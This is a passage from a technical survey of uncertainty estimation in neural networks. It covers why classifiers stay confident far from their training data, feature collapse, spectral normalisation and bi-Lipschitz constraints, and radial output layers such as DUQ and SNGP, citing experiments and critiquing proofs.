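They also give a theoretical analysis of deep ReLU networks without offsets. As depth and width grow, training drives each weight matrix towards rank one, so it responds mainly to a single direction. If the features at any layer have only a small component in that direction, the final output is small. The analysis covers only inputs of length at most 1. This restriction matters because multiplying an input by 1,000 also multiplies the network's output by 1,000, however small it was.

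Outputs do not always revert to the constant prediction. When Kang and colleagues altered images of digits adversarially, changing the pixels to mislead the network, its outputs moved away from that prediction and its features became larger. The same happened when they added impulse noise, which looks like scattered specks, to images of faces whose age a network had to predict. The predicted ages rose with the noise, and Kang and colleagues suspect that the network had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles. With blur, which removes texture, the predictions reverted as expected.

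Reversion does not always lead to uncertainty either. If 95 per cent of the scans in a medical training set show healthy tissue, the optimal constant solution gives "healthy" a probability of 0.95, and a classifier that reverts to it will be confident about unfamiliar scans. Kang and colleagues made use of the fact that the constant solution depends on the training objective. They trained a CIFAR-10 model to predict rewards of 1 for choosing the right class, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. Always choosing the same class gives an average reward of −3.5, so the best constant prediction favours abstaining. The model abstained more often as they added noise to the images, whereas nothing in an ordinary classifier's training favours abstaining.

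Their image models were all convolutional, and their only transformer classified text, so the experiments don't show how vision transformers behave. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) proves a similar collapse for another kind of transformer, the prior-data fitted network, which takes a table of labelled examples and a new case as input. Its attention layers compute a weighted average over the examples. If a case is so unlike the table that all the examples get about the same weight, the average no longer depends on the case, and all such cases get the same prediction. The equal weights are a strong assumption. Attention weights are exponentials of inner products, so if a remote case's internal vector grew longer, the weight would usually concentrate on a few examples instead.

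### The absence of familiar features

In *The Familiarity Hypothesis*, Dietterich and Guyer (2022) argue that strange images produce small features because hidden units learn to detect patterns that help identify the training classes. An object from a new class contains fewer of these patterns, so it activates fewer units and its largest logit is lower. On this account, a low logit reflects the absence of familiar features, and the presence of new ones contributes little.

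In a network trained on six of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, images from those classes activated about ten features above a threshold of 1 on average, and images from the other four classes activated about six. A second experiment blurred the objects in photographs to find which features depended on the object and which on the background. Features that normally signal a known object accounted for virtually all the variation in the largest logit across 857 images of new objects. In the image where this logit was lowest, weak activation of these features lowered it by 6.2, compared with 1.1 for the next most important group.

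If the hypothesis is right, hiding a familiar object should make it look novel. The largest logit separated known from new classes with an AUROC of 0.67 when images of the known objects were clear. When Dietterich and Guyer blurred the known objects, the AUROC fell to 0.54, close to guessing. They also predicted that richer features would improve the separation. Adding 80 CIFAR-100 classes to the training of a ten-class model raised its AUROC from 0.757 to 0.886.

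If a photograph shows a dog beside an unknown machine, a detector of this kind misses the machine because the dog activates all the usual features. *Don't Miss Out on Novelty* (2023) therefore adds a separate score for novel features. The detector also struggles with new classes that closely resemble old ones, since they share most of the familiar features. *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (2024) calls the resulting high confidence the "familiarity trap".

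### Larger inputs and unfamiliar inputs

The conflict between these findings largely disappears once one separates the length of a feature vector from its direction, as Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021), in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, do. Leaving aside offsets, a class's logit is the length of its weight vector, times the length of the feature vector z, times the cosine of the angle between the two. In the trained networks they examined, the weight vectors had similar lengths and pointed in roughly evenly spread directions. Suppose there are K classes, the spread is exactly even, all weight vectors have length 1, and z makes the angle θ with the weight vector of the predicted class. If z also has a cosine of −1/(K − 1) with all the other weight vectors, then

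confidence = 1 / (1 + (K − 1) exp(−‖z‖ (cos θ + 1/(K − 1))))

The table applies this simplified formula to ten classes, with illustrative values.

| Input | Length of z | cos θ | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar image | 10 | 0.9 | 0.9996 |
| Image with weaker features | 5 | 0.9 | 0.95 |
| Image with weaker features in an unusual combination | 5 | 0.4 | 0.59 |
| The same unusual image with its pixel values multiplied by 4 | 20 | 0.4 | 0.9997 |

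Replacing familiar patterns with unfamiliar ones tends to shorten z and turn it away from the weight vectors, which lowers confidence. Moving outwards along a ray eventually lengthens z in proportion to distance and leaves its direction almost fixed, which raises confidence, even for an image that was already unfamiliar. The last row assumes a ReLU network without offsets, where the length of z is exactly proportional to distance. Hein and colleagues use "far from the training data" to mean magnified inputs, whereas Pearce and colleagues use "far" to mean unfamiliar images with permitted pixel values. Kang and colleagues' exceptions also fit the formula, since adversarial changes and impulse noise both made the features larger.

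Rocha and colleagues propose a different reconciliation, restricting the claim that outputs diverge to regression networks without normalisation, partly because softmax outputs cannot exceed 1. That limit doesn't explain reversion, because a softmax output can still go to 1. Ziomek and colleagues come closer to explaining it. In their analysis of very wide ReLU networks with high-dimensional inputs, the kernel that governs predictions is almost constant while inputs are small. Most of that region may already be out-of-distribution, so the same network could give nearly constant outputs there and growing outputs farther out.

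With images, the two kinds of change can mix. A dim photograph remains valid if its pixel values double, so some movement along a ray is possible even within the permitted range. Pearce and colleagues tested the range more broadly by sampling over 100 million random black-and-white images of 9 by 9 pixels. Those that a digit classifier labelled most confidently all had features reminiscent of digits. But random sampling covers a tiny fraction of the 2⁸¹ possible images, and Nguyen and colleagues' evolutionary search found, without much difficulty, images of static that a network classified with confidence.

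Extrapolation can also occur inside a network whose original inputs are bounded. In 2025 Ziomek and colleagues trained small networks to predict people's ages from features that a frozen convolutional network had extracted from photographs of their faces. They left one ethnicity category out of the training data. On this group, R² was 0.47 with layer normalisation before the first trainable layer and clearly lower without any normalisation, although the designs did about equally well on the other groups. The task was regression, so the experiment does not measure softmax confidence.

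### How much each problem costs on image benchmarks

Pearce and colleagues report that the softmax confidence of ordinary networks typically reaches an AUROC between 0.75 and 0.99 at detecting OOD images, and that methods designed for this task usually add only 0.01 to 0.05. To find out why detection falls short of perfect, they trained networks on each of five image collections and used the other four as OOD data. They compared the entropy of the softmax probabilities with the improbability of an input's features under a mixture of Gaussians fitted to the training features. The second score can flag an input even when it lies far from the decision boundaries.

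They attribute the gain from the second score to extrapolation, meaning OOD features that land where the softmax is confident. They think the AUROC still falls short of perfect because the features of OOD and training images overlap.

| Training data | AUROC of softmax entropy | Lost to extrapolation | Lost to feature overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.963 | 0.032 | 0.005 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 0.887 | 0.097 | 0.015 |
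| Street numbers | 0.909 | 0.023 | 0.068 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.857 | 0.036 | 0.107 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.806 | 0.020 | 0.175 |

On average, extrapolation lowered AUROC by 0.042 and overlap lowered it by 0.074, but extrapolation was the larger problem for the two simple greyscale datasets. Overlap was the larger problem for the three datasets of colour photographs. The split is approximate, because any weakness of the Gaussian mixture counts as overlap, and the loss attributed to extrapolation includes the effect of inherently ambiguous training images. AUROC reflects only rankings, so these figures don't measure how high the confidence on OOD images was.

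Both losses nearly vanished when Pearce and colleagues fine-tuned an ImageNet-pretrained network on each of five specialised collections, including satellite images, flowers and bean leaves. Softmax entropy then averaged 0.995. However, each model only had to recognise images from the other four collections as foreign, and some of these collections, such as satellite images and bean leaves, have little in common.

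## Why do hidden layers lose distances, and how can they be made to keep them?

Most of the detection loss that Pearce and colleagues measured on colour photographs came from overlap, where unfamiliar images had features like those of the training images. When a network maps clearly different inputs to nearly the same features, this is called feature collapse. The output layer receives only the features, so it must give inputs with the same features the same confidence, however accurately it measures distance.

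In *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty*, van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2021) trained a network to separate two classes, each a round cluster of points in a plane. They then passed a grid of unrelated points through its hidden layers and plotted where each one landed. The network had flattened the plane to a single line, and the features of one point that was far from both classes in the plane lay on top of class data. A second network, with skip connections and limits on its weights, kept the points in roughly their original arrangement, with that point still separate from both classes.

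### What training rewards

Training a classifier does little to make its hidden layers preserve distances between inputs. In the earlier example with clusters centred at (−5, 0) and (5, 0), only the horizontal coordinate helps separate the classes. Hidden layers that output this coordinate alone lose no accuracy, but they give the remote point (5, 100) the same features as the centre of class B. A GP that used those features would be equally certain at both points.

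Liu and colleagues explain how training actively distorts distances. The loss keeps falling as the logits of the correct classes grow, and the network can increase them by stretching its features along the few directions that separate the classes. Distances in all other directions become small by comparison, so the network overreacts to changes along the stretched directions and hardly responds to others, including those that might reveal an unfamiliar input. Postels, Segu and colleagues (2022), in *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty*, add that networks can improve their performance on the training data by exploiting spurious correlations. If a background often appears with a class, for example, the network may discard much of the information about the object in front of it.

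Deep kernel learning, which places a GP on a network's features and trains the two together, has a further problem. Its training objective is the log marginal likelihood, the log of the probability density that the model assigns to the training labels y. For regression, with the kernel matrix K and noise variance s² defined as before, it is

log p(y) = −½ yᵀC⁻¹y − ½ log|C| + constant, where C = K + s²I

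The first term measures how well the model fits the labels. The second penalizes complexity, and |C| is the determinant of C. When two inputs have nearly the same features, two rows of K are nearly identical, and without noise the determinant approaches zero. Its logarithm then goes to minus infinity and the objective to plus infinity. Training can't raise the objective this way in an ordinary GP, because the inputs are fixed, but in deep kernel learning the network can move them closer together.

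Van Amersfoort and colleagues build on an earlier result that the first term equals −N/2 once training has found the best scale for the kernel. They conclude that the objective can then improve only through the determinant, by pulling features together. Their argument leaves out the effect of the labels on the best scale. The table gives the objective for two noise-free training points with labels of 1 or −1 and a radial kernel of length scale 1, relative to its value when the two feature vectors are very far apart.

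| Distance between the two feature vectors | Same label | Opposite labels |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | +0.01 | −0.01 |
| 1 | +0.70 | −0.70 |
| 0.1 | +3.00 | −3.00 |

The objective gives an unbounded reward for collapsing inputs that share a label and an unbounded penalty for collapsing inputs with different labels. Training should therefore pull each class together and keep the classes apart, which also suits classification.

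The argument concerns only training points, because OOD inputs do not appear in the objective. OOD inputs collapse as a side effect, when the map that pulls a class together also contracts the space around it. The formula holds only for regression. For classification, van Amersfoort and colleagues maximise a lower bound on the marginal likelihood and expect the same pressure toward collapse.

### How much collapse costs on photographs

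Van Amersfoort and colleagues trained two existing deep-kernel methods, SV-DKL and GPDNN, on CIFAR-10 and used photographs of street numbers (the SVHN dataset) as OOD data. Both methods summarise the training set with a few learned reference points, which SV-DKL restricts to a grid. They ran each method once with an unconstrained network and once with one designed to preserve distances.

| Output layer | Network | Accuracy (%) | AUROC |
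|---|---|---|---|
| SV-DKL | VGG-19, unconstrained | 93.6 | 0.498 |
| SV-DKL | Wide ResNet, constrained | 95.7 | 0.959 |
| GPDNN | VGG-19, unconstrained | 93.7 | 0.876 |
| GPDNN | Wide ResNet, constrained | 95.6 | 0.958 |
| Ordinary softmax | Wide ResNet, unconstrained | 96.2 | 0.932 |

Without constraints, SV-DKL classified CIFAR-10 images well but did no better than guessing at telling them apart from images of street numbers. So a model can be accurate on familiar data and still fail completely to recognize unfamiliar data, even when its output layer is a GP.

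The comparison cannot show how much of the improvement comes from the constraint, because the type of network changed too. VGG-19 is a plain stack of convolutional layers, while a Wide ResNet has skip connections and was more accurate here. An unconstrained Wide ResNet with an ordinary output layer already reached 0.932 (last row). Isolating the constraint's effect would require also testing a GP on an unconstrained Wide ResNet. Liu and colleagues ran that test with their own GP layer, and the AUROC was 0.964 without the constraint and 0.960 with it.

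### The bi-Lipschitz condition

The constraint in question comes from a standard definition. A map h is bi-Lipschitz if there are two positive constants L₁ and L₂ such that, for every pair of inputs,

L₁ ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖ ≤ L₂ ‖x − x′‖

The lower bound rules out collapse, since it forces distant inputs to have distant features. The upper bound stops small changes to the input, such as faint noise, from moving the features a long way.

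The values of the constants matter as much as their existence. In the two-cluster example, hidden layers that output only the horizontal coordinate violate the condition because they shrink vertical distances to zero. If they also output one hundredth of the vertical coordinate, they satisfy it with L₁ = 0.01 and L₂ = 1. But the features of (5, 100) are then only one unit from those of the centre of class B. A GP with a length scale of 1 would have about 63 per cent of its prior variance there, even though the input is nearly a hundred units from the data.

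### Three ways to impose it

One approach adds a penalty to the training loss. DUQ, an earlier method from van Amersfoort's group, uses a two-sided gradient penalty. At each training input, it measures how fast the network's output changes with the input and penalises the squared difference between this rate and a fixed target. Rates below the target suggest collapse, and rates above it suggest oversensitivity.

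The penalty is easy to write down but slows training, which has to differentiate a quantity that is already a derivative. In van Amersfoort and colleagues' tests, DUQ took 3.5 times as long to train as an ordinary Wide ResNet. The penalty is also a soft constraint. Training can leave some of it in place in exchange for a better fit, and the result depends on how heavily the loss weights it. It constrains the network only at the training inputs, but distance awareness is needed away from them. Liu and colleagues found that the penalty could destabilise the training of deep residual networks and that it restricted the model too much on CIFAR-100. Postels and colleagues could not get DUQ to converge on that dataset, though they attribute this to its running estimates of class centres rather than to the penalty.

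Invertible networks are at the other extreme. They use only reversible layers and never reduce the number of dimensions. The input can always be recovered from the features, so two different inputs cannot have the same features. Van Amersfoort and colleagues note that this approach can guarantee a bi-Lipschitz map, but needs much more memory and can be hard to train. To preserve distances, reversible layers must also limit how much they compress them. The function tanh, for example, is invertible, but it maps 10 and 20 to values that differ by about four billionths.

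The most common method combines skip connections with spectral normalisation, which limits how far each weight matrix can stretch a vector. SNGP, by Liu and colleagues, and DUE, by van Amersfoort and colleagues, both use it with a GP output layer. DUE adds it to GPDNN and simplifies the training. The method adds little computing time. One pass through CIFAR-10 took 107 seconds with DUE and 103 with an ordinary Wide ResNet, and the extra four seconds include the GP's computation.

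### What a residual block guarantees

As before, if the branch g(x) of each residual block x + g(x) multiplies distances by at most α, then n blocks multiply them by at least (1 − α)ⁿ and at most (1 + α)ⁿ. With α = 0.1 the distortion after ten blocks is mild, but larger values of α give much weaker guarantees:

| Limit α on each branch | Smallest factor after ten blocks | Largest factor after ten blocks |
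|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.35 | 2.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 58 |
| 0.9 | 0.0000000001 | 613 |
| 3 | 0 | 1,048,576 |

With α = 0.5, distances may shrink about 1,000-fold or grow about 58-fold. The ratio of these two factors, 3¹⁰ or 59,049, matters most because a GP can undo a uniform change of scale by adjusting its length scale. A network could satisfy the bound and still shrink the distance to an OOD input by that ratio relative to distances within a class, though real networks need not come near this worst case.

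A small α keeps every block close to the identity, which restricts what the network can learn. Liu and colleagues therefore tune the limit on validation data and aim to preserve distances approximately.

### Spectral normalisation in practice

The spectral norm of a matrix, its largest singular value, is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. ReLUs never increase the distance between two inputs, so a branch consisting of one weight matrix W and a ReLU has a Lipschitz constant no larger than the spectral norm of W. After each training step, spectral normalisation estimates this norm and, if the estimate λ exceeds a chosen limit c, replaces W with (c/λ)W. For a branch with several layers, the upper bound on the Lipschitz constant is the product of the layers' spectral norms.

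Computing all the singular values at every step would be slow, so implementations use power iteration. They start with a random vector v, multiply it by W and then by Wᵀ, rescale the result to length 1, and repeat. Each round multiplies the part of v along each singular direction by the square of that direction's singular value before rescaling, so the direction that W stretches most soon dominates. The length of Wv is then an estimate of the largest singular value.

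If a matrix stretches one direction by 4 and leaves the other unchanged, and the starting vector is halfway between the two, the estimated norm is 2.92 at first, 3.993 after one round and 3.99997 after two. The estimate converges more slowly when the two largest singular values are close. DUE uses one round per training step, as does the version of SNGP that Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) benchmark in *probly*, a software package for uncertainty methods. One round is usually enough because the weights change little between steps and the computation can continue from the previous vector. But the estimate can never exceed the true norm, so the normalised matrix may end up slightly above its limit.

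Convolutions complicate this because their matrices can be enormous. A layer with 160 channels on a grid of 32 by 32 pixels has 163,840 inputs, and a matrix with as many outputs would have about 27 billion entries. Power iteration can avoid building this matrix by applying the convolution and its transpose directly. Van Amersfoort and colleagues' procedure is exact for fully connected layers and for convolutions that cover one pixel at a time. For larger convolutions it gives a lower bound on the norm, so the true norm may exceed the limit by more than the error from power iteration. Postels and colleagues point out that computing the exact singular values of convolutional layers takes too much computation.

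SNGP leaves a more obvious gap because it applies spectral normalisation to the convolutions but not to batch normalisation. After training, batch normalisation multiplies each channel by a learned scale divided by the channel's standard deviation, and the largest of these ratios is its Lipschitz constant. Van Amersfoort and colleagues measured the ratios in 15 ordinary Wide ResNets and found values up to about 12, with 95 per cent above 1. If a branch contains a convolution limited to 0.9 followed by batch normalisation with a factor of 12, the limit for the branch is 10.8, which is above 1, so the lower bound on distances no longer holds. DUE therefore limits the batch normalisation too.

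### The limits used are too high

The lower bound requires α to be below 1, but the methods rarely satisfy this. Van Amersfoort and colleagues chose a limit of 3, the lowest that did not noticeably reduce accuracy. Hofman and colleagues ran SNGP with a limit of 6. A branch with two convolutions, each limited to 3, can stretch distances up to ninefold.

Once α reaches 1, the branch can cancel the skip connection. For example, g(x) = −x has a Lipschitz constant of exactly 1, and it makes the block x + g(x) output zero for every input. A larger limit, such as 3 or 6, also allows this. It still bounds how much the network can stretch distances, but that alone does not prevent collapse.

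Smith, Huang and colleagues raise this objection in *Can convolutional ResNets approximately preserve input distances?* (2021), even though their group had helped to develop the methods. Their results also show why practitioners prefer loose limits. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 94.5 per cent with a limit of 0.9, which gives a genuine lower bound, and 95.8 per cent with a limit of 3, which does not.

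### Fewer dimensions than the input

Their other objection is that a map to a space with fewer dimensions cannot be bi-Lipschitz, which would be true even if every limit were below 1. Image networks nearly always reduce dimensions. For example, the Wide ResNet in DUE turns the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image into 640 features.

The proof uses a theorem of topology, Brouwer's invariance of domain, which implies that a continuous map from any number of dimensions into fewer always gives some pair of inputs the same output. A simple case is a map from the plane to a line. As a point moves once around a circle, the map's value rises from its lowest to its highest and comes back down, so it takes every value in between at least twice. Two different points therefore get the same output, and no positive L₁ can satisfy the lower bound.

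Smith and colleagues also describe how to find inputs that are far apart but have nearly the same features. Near any image, a small change to the input changes the features approximately linearly, through a matrix of derivatives called the Jacobian. With 3,072 inputs and 640 features, the Jacobian's null space contains at least 2,432 independent directions. A step of length ε in one of these directions changes the features only by an amount proportional to ε². The method then recomputes the Jacobian and takes another step in a similar direction. After C/ε steps, the input has moved a distance of about C, while the features have changed by an amount proportional to Cε, which can be made arbitrarily small by taking smaller steps.

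The map from (x, y) to x² + y² shows this. Its null direction at any point is at right angles to the line from the origin. Starting at (1, 0), where the output is 1, taking ten steps of length 0.1 along the null direction at each point raises the output to 1.1. Taking a hundred steps of length 0.01 raises it only to 1.01. Both paths end about 0.96 units from the start.

For real networks, the Jacobian is too large to decompose at every step. Smith and colleagues instead draw a random direction and remove the part that would change the distance between the current features and the original ones. On CIFAR-10, they moved images about 4.5 units this way. The features moved by 0.89 on average in networks with spectral normalisation and a limit of 0.9, and by 0.67 in networks without it. Normalisation thus made collisions somewhat harder to find, but the search is not the best possible, and the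 networks' features may differ in scale.

The dimension theorem concerns the full set of possible inputs. Distances among a finite set of images, or among images on a low-dimensional surface within pixel space, can still survive a large reduction in dimension. Liu and colleagues cite a result of this kind to defend their approach, but an OOD input need not lie on the surface that the training images occupy. They also accept that strict preservation is impossible for networks that reduce dimension, and consider it undesirable anyway because it would restrict what the network can learn. Van Amersfoort and colleagues list the reduction in dimension as a limitation of DUE. Gillis and Trappenberg nevertheless repeat the original explanation in 2026, writing that spectral normalisation makes the features approximately distance-preserving.

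The objection does not necessarily apply to tabular data, where hidden layers are often wider than the input. *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk* (2026) reports that spectral normalisation improved the epistemic uncertainty estimates of four single-network methods on datasets with 4 to 21 input columns.

### Which differences between images survive

Smith and colleagues looked for a weaker property that image networks might still have, rather than concluding that spectral normalisation is useless. They found a candidate in the frequencies of an image. Any image is a sum of wave patterns, in which low frequencies describe broad areas of light and dark and high frequencies describe fine detail.

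Convolutional networks shrink images by downsampling. A convolution with a stride of 2, for instance, is equivalent to an ordinary convolution followed by discarding every second pixel in each direction. Discarding pixels loses only some of the frequencies. The row 1, −1, 1, −1 becomes 1, 1, as does the constant row 1, 1, 1, 1, so the two can no longer be told apart. A wave that changes slowly from pixel to pixel is preserved. By the Nyquist–Shannon theorem, the boundary between the frequencies that are kept and those that are lost is half the new sampling rate. If a filter first removes everything above this boundary, the frequencies below it are not distorted.

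The remaining question is whether the residual blocks preserve low-frequency differences until the downsampling steps. Convolutions strengthen or weaken each frequency separately, but ReLUs mix frequencies. Setting the negative pixels to zero multiplies the image by a mask of ones and zeros, which spreads each frequency over others. Smith and colleagues argue that if low frequencies dominate the difference between two images, meaning that no other band of the same width is stronger, this spreading can only reduce the low-frequency part.

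With a limit α below 1, the branch then scales low-frequency distances to at most α times their original size. By the same argument as for a single residual block, the block keeps at least 1 − α of the low-frequency distance. To extend this to a whole network, the difference must also be dominated by low frequencies at every intermediate layer.

These conditions are insufficient. For example, the four-pixel rows (3, 3, −1, 1) and (1, 1, −0.5, 1) differ by (2, 2, −0.5, 0), whose strongest frequency is the lowest one, the average. The residual block x − 0.875 max(0, x), whose branch has a Lipschitz constant of 0.875, maps these rows to (0.375, 0.375, −1, 0.125) and (0.125, 0.125, −0.5, 0.125), which have the same average. The block has erased the low-frequency difference, although by the theorem at least an eighth of it should remain. The error in the proof is to replace the frequency components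 with their absolute values. Components can have opposite signs and partly cancel, and a ReLU can remove the part that did the cancelling.

The case for low-frequency preservation therefore rests on experiments. Smith and colleagues trained Wide ResNets on three datasets, with limits of 0.9, 0.95, 0.99, 3, 6 and 9 and with no normalisation. They modified the networks to suit the theory by moving batch normalisation out of the branches and adding a blur before each downsampling step. They checked how often low frequencies dominated and how often a branch reduced the low-frequency distance between two images from the same dataset.

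| Dataset | Images dominated by low frequencies | Lowest share at any hidden layer | Branch reduces distance, limit below 1 | Lowest share in any block, limit of 3 or more, or none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 80% | 18% | 100% | 55% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 86% | 18% | 100% | 85% |
| CIFAR-10 | 66% | 17% | 100% | 100% |

Low frequencies often did not dominate in the hidden layers, but the branches still nearly always reduced the distances. Most of the exceptions came from the first block of the digit networks without a limit below 1. Networks with loose limits tended to violate the property early in training and satisfy it later, and Smith and colleagues could not explain why.

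This result is encouraging but weaker than it looks. The paper describes its check in two ways: one applies the low-frequency filter after the branch, and the other applies it before. If the filter came first, a limit below 1 guarantees a score of 100 per cent. The check also records only whether the branch reduced a distance, so the distance left after the block could still be tiny. Both images in each pair came from the same dataset, whereas feature collapse is a problem mainly between familiar and unfamiliar images.

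Networks without spectral normalisation also got perfect scores on CIFAR-10. If ordinary training already produces the property on that dataset, the property cannot explain any benefit of normalisation there. In the same experiments, the average AUROC for both OOD datasets paired with CIFAR-10 was highest without spectral normalisation.

A deliberate search could still find violations of the property. In theory, low-frequency changes to an image should move its features more than high-frequency changes do. But in networks with a limit of 0.9, when the search looked for near-collisions, low-frequency changes moved the features by 0.63 and high-frequency changes moved them by 0.90. When Smith and colleagues inserted a low-frequency filter after every block, the search no longer found low-frequency changes that left the features nearly the same, but the filters greatly reduced accuracy.

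### Pixel distance and meaning

These bounds all concern distances between pixel values, and Postels and colleagues doubt that such distances mean much for images. They offer this as a reason why stronger distance constraints were not consistently associated with better OOD detection in their tests.

Liu and colleagues reply that preserving surface distance still helps preserve distance in meaning. They consider two ways the distances can disagree: noise can change many pixels without changing what a picture shows, and adding the single word "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence. They show that in both cases the distance between features is still bounded above and below by multiples of the distance in meaning, though with looser constants. But the constants depend on the pair of inputs, and suitable constants always exist for a single pair whose meanings and features both differ. The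 result therefore adds little to the fact that the features differ.

They think data augmentation, which trains a network on altered copies of its examples, helps more directly. The network can learn to ignore rotation from rotated photographs with the same label, and to respond to "not" from pairs of sentences with and without that word. This can make distances between features match distances in meaning more closely than a uniform limit on the weights can. The effect is strongest near the training examples, whereas spectral normalisation acts on the whole input space.

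Other methods are designed to preserve information without choosing a distance. Postels and colleagues describe contrastive training, which makes features distinguish individual images as well as classes, and MIR, which adds a second network to reconstruct the input from the features. Hidden layers that keep only the horizontal coordinate of the two clusters would fail the reconstruction task, but they would pass if they also output a hundredth of the vertical coordinate, because the second network can multiply it by 100. A GP using these features would still treat (5, 100) as lying one unit from the centre of class B.

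## How can an output layer make confidence fall with distance?

A standard output layer stays confident far from the training data even when the features preserve distances. Most proposed replacements compare an input's features with reference points, using a radial kernel whose value shrinks to zero as the distance grows.

### Radial basis networks

The simplest classifier of this kind is the radial basis network, which is older than deep learning. Its logit for class k is

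fₖ(x) = Σₗ aₖₗ exp(−γ‖x − xₗ‖²)

where the xₗ are the training inputs, the aₖₗ are trained weights and γ sets how quickly each term fades. Far from all the training inputs every term is close to zero, so all the logits are too, and the softmax gives every class nearly the same probability.

Hein and colleagues prove this in the second theorem of their paper on ReLU networks, which also gives the distance required. Let r be the distance from x to the nearest training input and K the number of classes. For each pair of classes, add up the absolute differences between their weights, and let A be the largest of these sums. If

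r² ≥ (1/γ) log(A / log(1 + Kε))

then every class probability is within ε of 1/K. The proof is short. No two logits can differ by more than A exp(−γr²), and the condition keeps this below log(1 + Kε). No class can then be more than 1 + Kε times as probable as another, which leaves each probability within ε of 1/K.

The earlier ReLU example had class A around −1, class B around 1 and a logit difference of 2x. A radial classifier for the same problem has one centre at −1, one at 1, and γ = 1. Its logit difference is

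2.04 (exp(−(x − 1)²) − exp(−(x + 1)²))

where the factor 2.04 makes its confidence at x = 1 equal to the ReLU network's.

| Input x | Confidence with logit difference 2x | Confidence of the radial classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.68 |
| 3 | 0.9975 | 0.51 |
| 10 | 0.999999998 | 0.50 |

For this classifier, A is 4.07. By the theorem, its probabilities are within 0.01 of one half at any input at least 2.31 units from both centres, and within a millionth at 3.81 units. The size of the weights has little effect on these distances because A appears inside a logarithm. Making every weight a million times larger would raise the first distance only from 2.31 to 4.38.

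The result depends on the formula having no constant offsets. If class B's logit had an extra constant of 2, the classifier's confidence in B would approach 0.88 as inputs moved farther from the training data.

The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the distances are meaningful. Distances between raw pixels often aren't. If hidden layers precede the output layer, r becomes a distance between features, which feature collapse can make misleading. Hein and colleagues describe finding a class of neural networks with a similar guarantee as a very important open problem.

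### DUQ: one centroid for each class

Radial output layers were hard to train in deep networks. DUQ, short for deterministic uncertainty quantification, made this practical on small image datasets. van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network*, give each class c a centroid e_c, a vector of n numbers, and a matrix W_c that maps the features h(x) into the same space. The score for class c is

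k_c(x) = exp(−‖W_c h(x) − e_c‖² / (2nℓ²))

with length scale ℓ. The network predicts the class with the highest score and uses that score as its certainty. The separate matrices allow each class to ignore different features.

Here ℓ is 0.1, chosen because it gave the best validation accuracy. If each coordinate of W_c h(x) is off by 0.1, the score is 0.61. The score falls to 0.14 when each is off by 0.2 and to 0.01 when each is off by 0.3.

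DUQ's scores do not have to add up to 1, so they can all be low, which a softmax does not allow. Suppose a two-class model gives an unfamiliar image scores of 0.02 and 0.0001. Dividing both by their sum would turn the first into 0.995, whereas DUQ reports 0.02. However, these scores are not probabilities. A low score also does not show whether an input is ambiguous or unfamiliar. The model can express ambiguity by placing two centroids close together and mapping an ambiguous input between them, and van Amersfoort and colleagues have no formal way to tell ambiguity and unfamiliarity apart.

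Earlier radial networks suffered from vanishing gradients and unstable centroids. DUQ's loss deals with the gradients by treating each class as a separate yes-or-no question:

loss = −log k_y(x) − Σ log(1 − k_c(x)), where y is the correct class and the sum runs over the others

The logarithm in the first term undoes the exponential and leaves the squared distance to the correct centroid, divided by a constant. The loss therefore pulls a distant training example strongly towards its centroid, although the score itself is almost flat at that distance. The other terms matter only when the example is close to a wrong centroid.

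For the centroids, DUQ uses a moving average instead of gradient descent. After each batch it updates a running count and a running sum for every class:

count_c ← g · count_c + (1 − g) · (number of examples of class c in the batch)

sum_c ← g · sum_c + (1 − g) · (sum of W_c h(x) over those examples)

The centroid is the sum divided by the count. With g = 0.999, a batch loses half its influence after about 700 further batches, so the centroids move slowly. Training still tends to push them ever farther apart, and DUQ needs a penalty on the size of the network's weights to stop this.

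None of this controls the features of inputs away from the training data, so DUQ adds the two-sided gradient penalty, applied to the sum of the scores with a target gradient length of 1. This target conflicts with the rest of the loss, which pulls each example towards its centroid, where the score peaks and its gradient is zero. On two crescent-shaped classes, DUQ was certain only near the data. Without the penalty, or with a version that penalized only large gradients, patches of high certainty extended well outside the data.

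The radial layer itself adds little computing time. One pass through CIFAR-10 took 21 seconds with a softmax network, 27 seconds with DUQ without the penalty, and 103 seconds with it. The layer also matched the accuracy of softmax on Fashion-MNIST, at 92.4 per cent.

### DUQ with many classes

DUQ becomes much harder to use when there are many classes. *Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification for Single Deterministic Neural Network* (2022) reports that it failed to converge properly on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. The paper attributes this to the gradient penalty, whereas Postels and colleagues suspect the running centroids. Replacing the penalty with spectral normalisation made training possible, first with a pretrained network and then, after careful tuning, from scratch. But the AUROC on street numbers still had a spread of 6.3 percentage points, against 1.6 for the paper's own method, so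 the penalty was probably not the only problem.

The number of examples per class in a batch also supports the other explanation. A batch of 128 images contains about 13 examples of each class when there are ten classes, about one when there are a hundred, and usually none of a given class when there are a thousand. When a class rarely appears in a batch, its centroid depends on features that the network computed many steps ago, and the network has changed since.

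The class matrices also become large. With 512 features and the centroid size of 512 that Hofman and colleagues use, each matrix has 262,144 weights, so ten classes need 2.6 million weights and a thousand need 262 million. To compare SNGP with DUQ, Liu and colleagues kept DUQ's penalty but replaced its radial layer with their own GP layer, because they considered the radial layer too hard to scale.

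DUQ remains a common reference point. *A provable control of sensitivity of neural networks through a direct parameterization* (2024) keeps DUQ's output layer but replaces the penalty with hidden layers that are bi-Lipschitz by construction. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), an introduction to the field, presents DUQ as one of two ways to estimate uncertainty from a single network's features.

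### SNGP: a Gaussian process built from cosines

SNGP's output layer is a Gaussian process. To avoid the cost of an exact GP, it approximates the radial kernel with D random features:

φ(x) = √(2σ²/D) cos(W h(x) + b)

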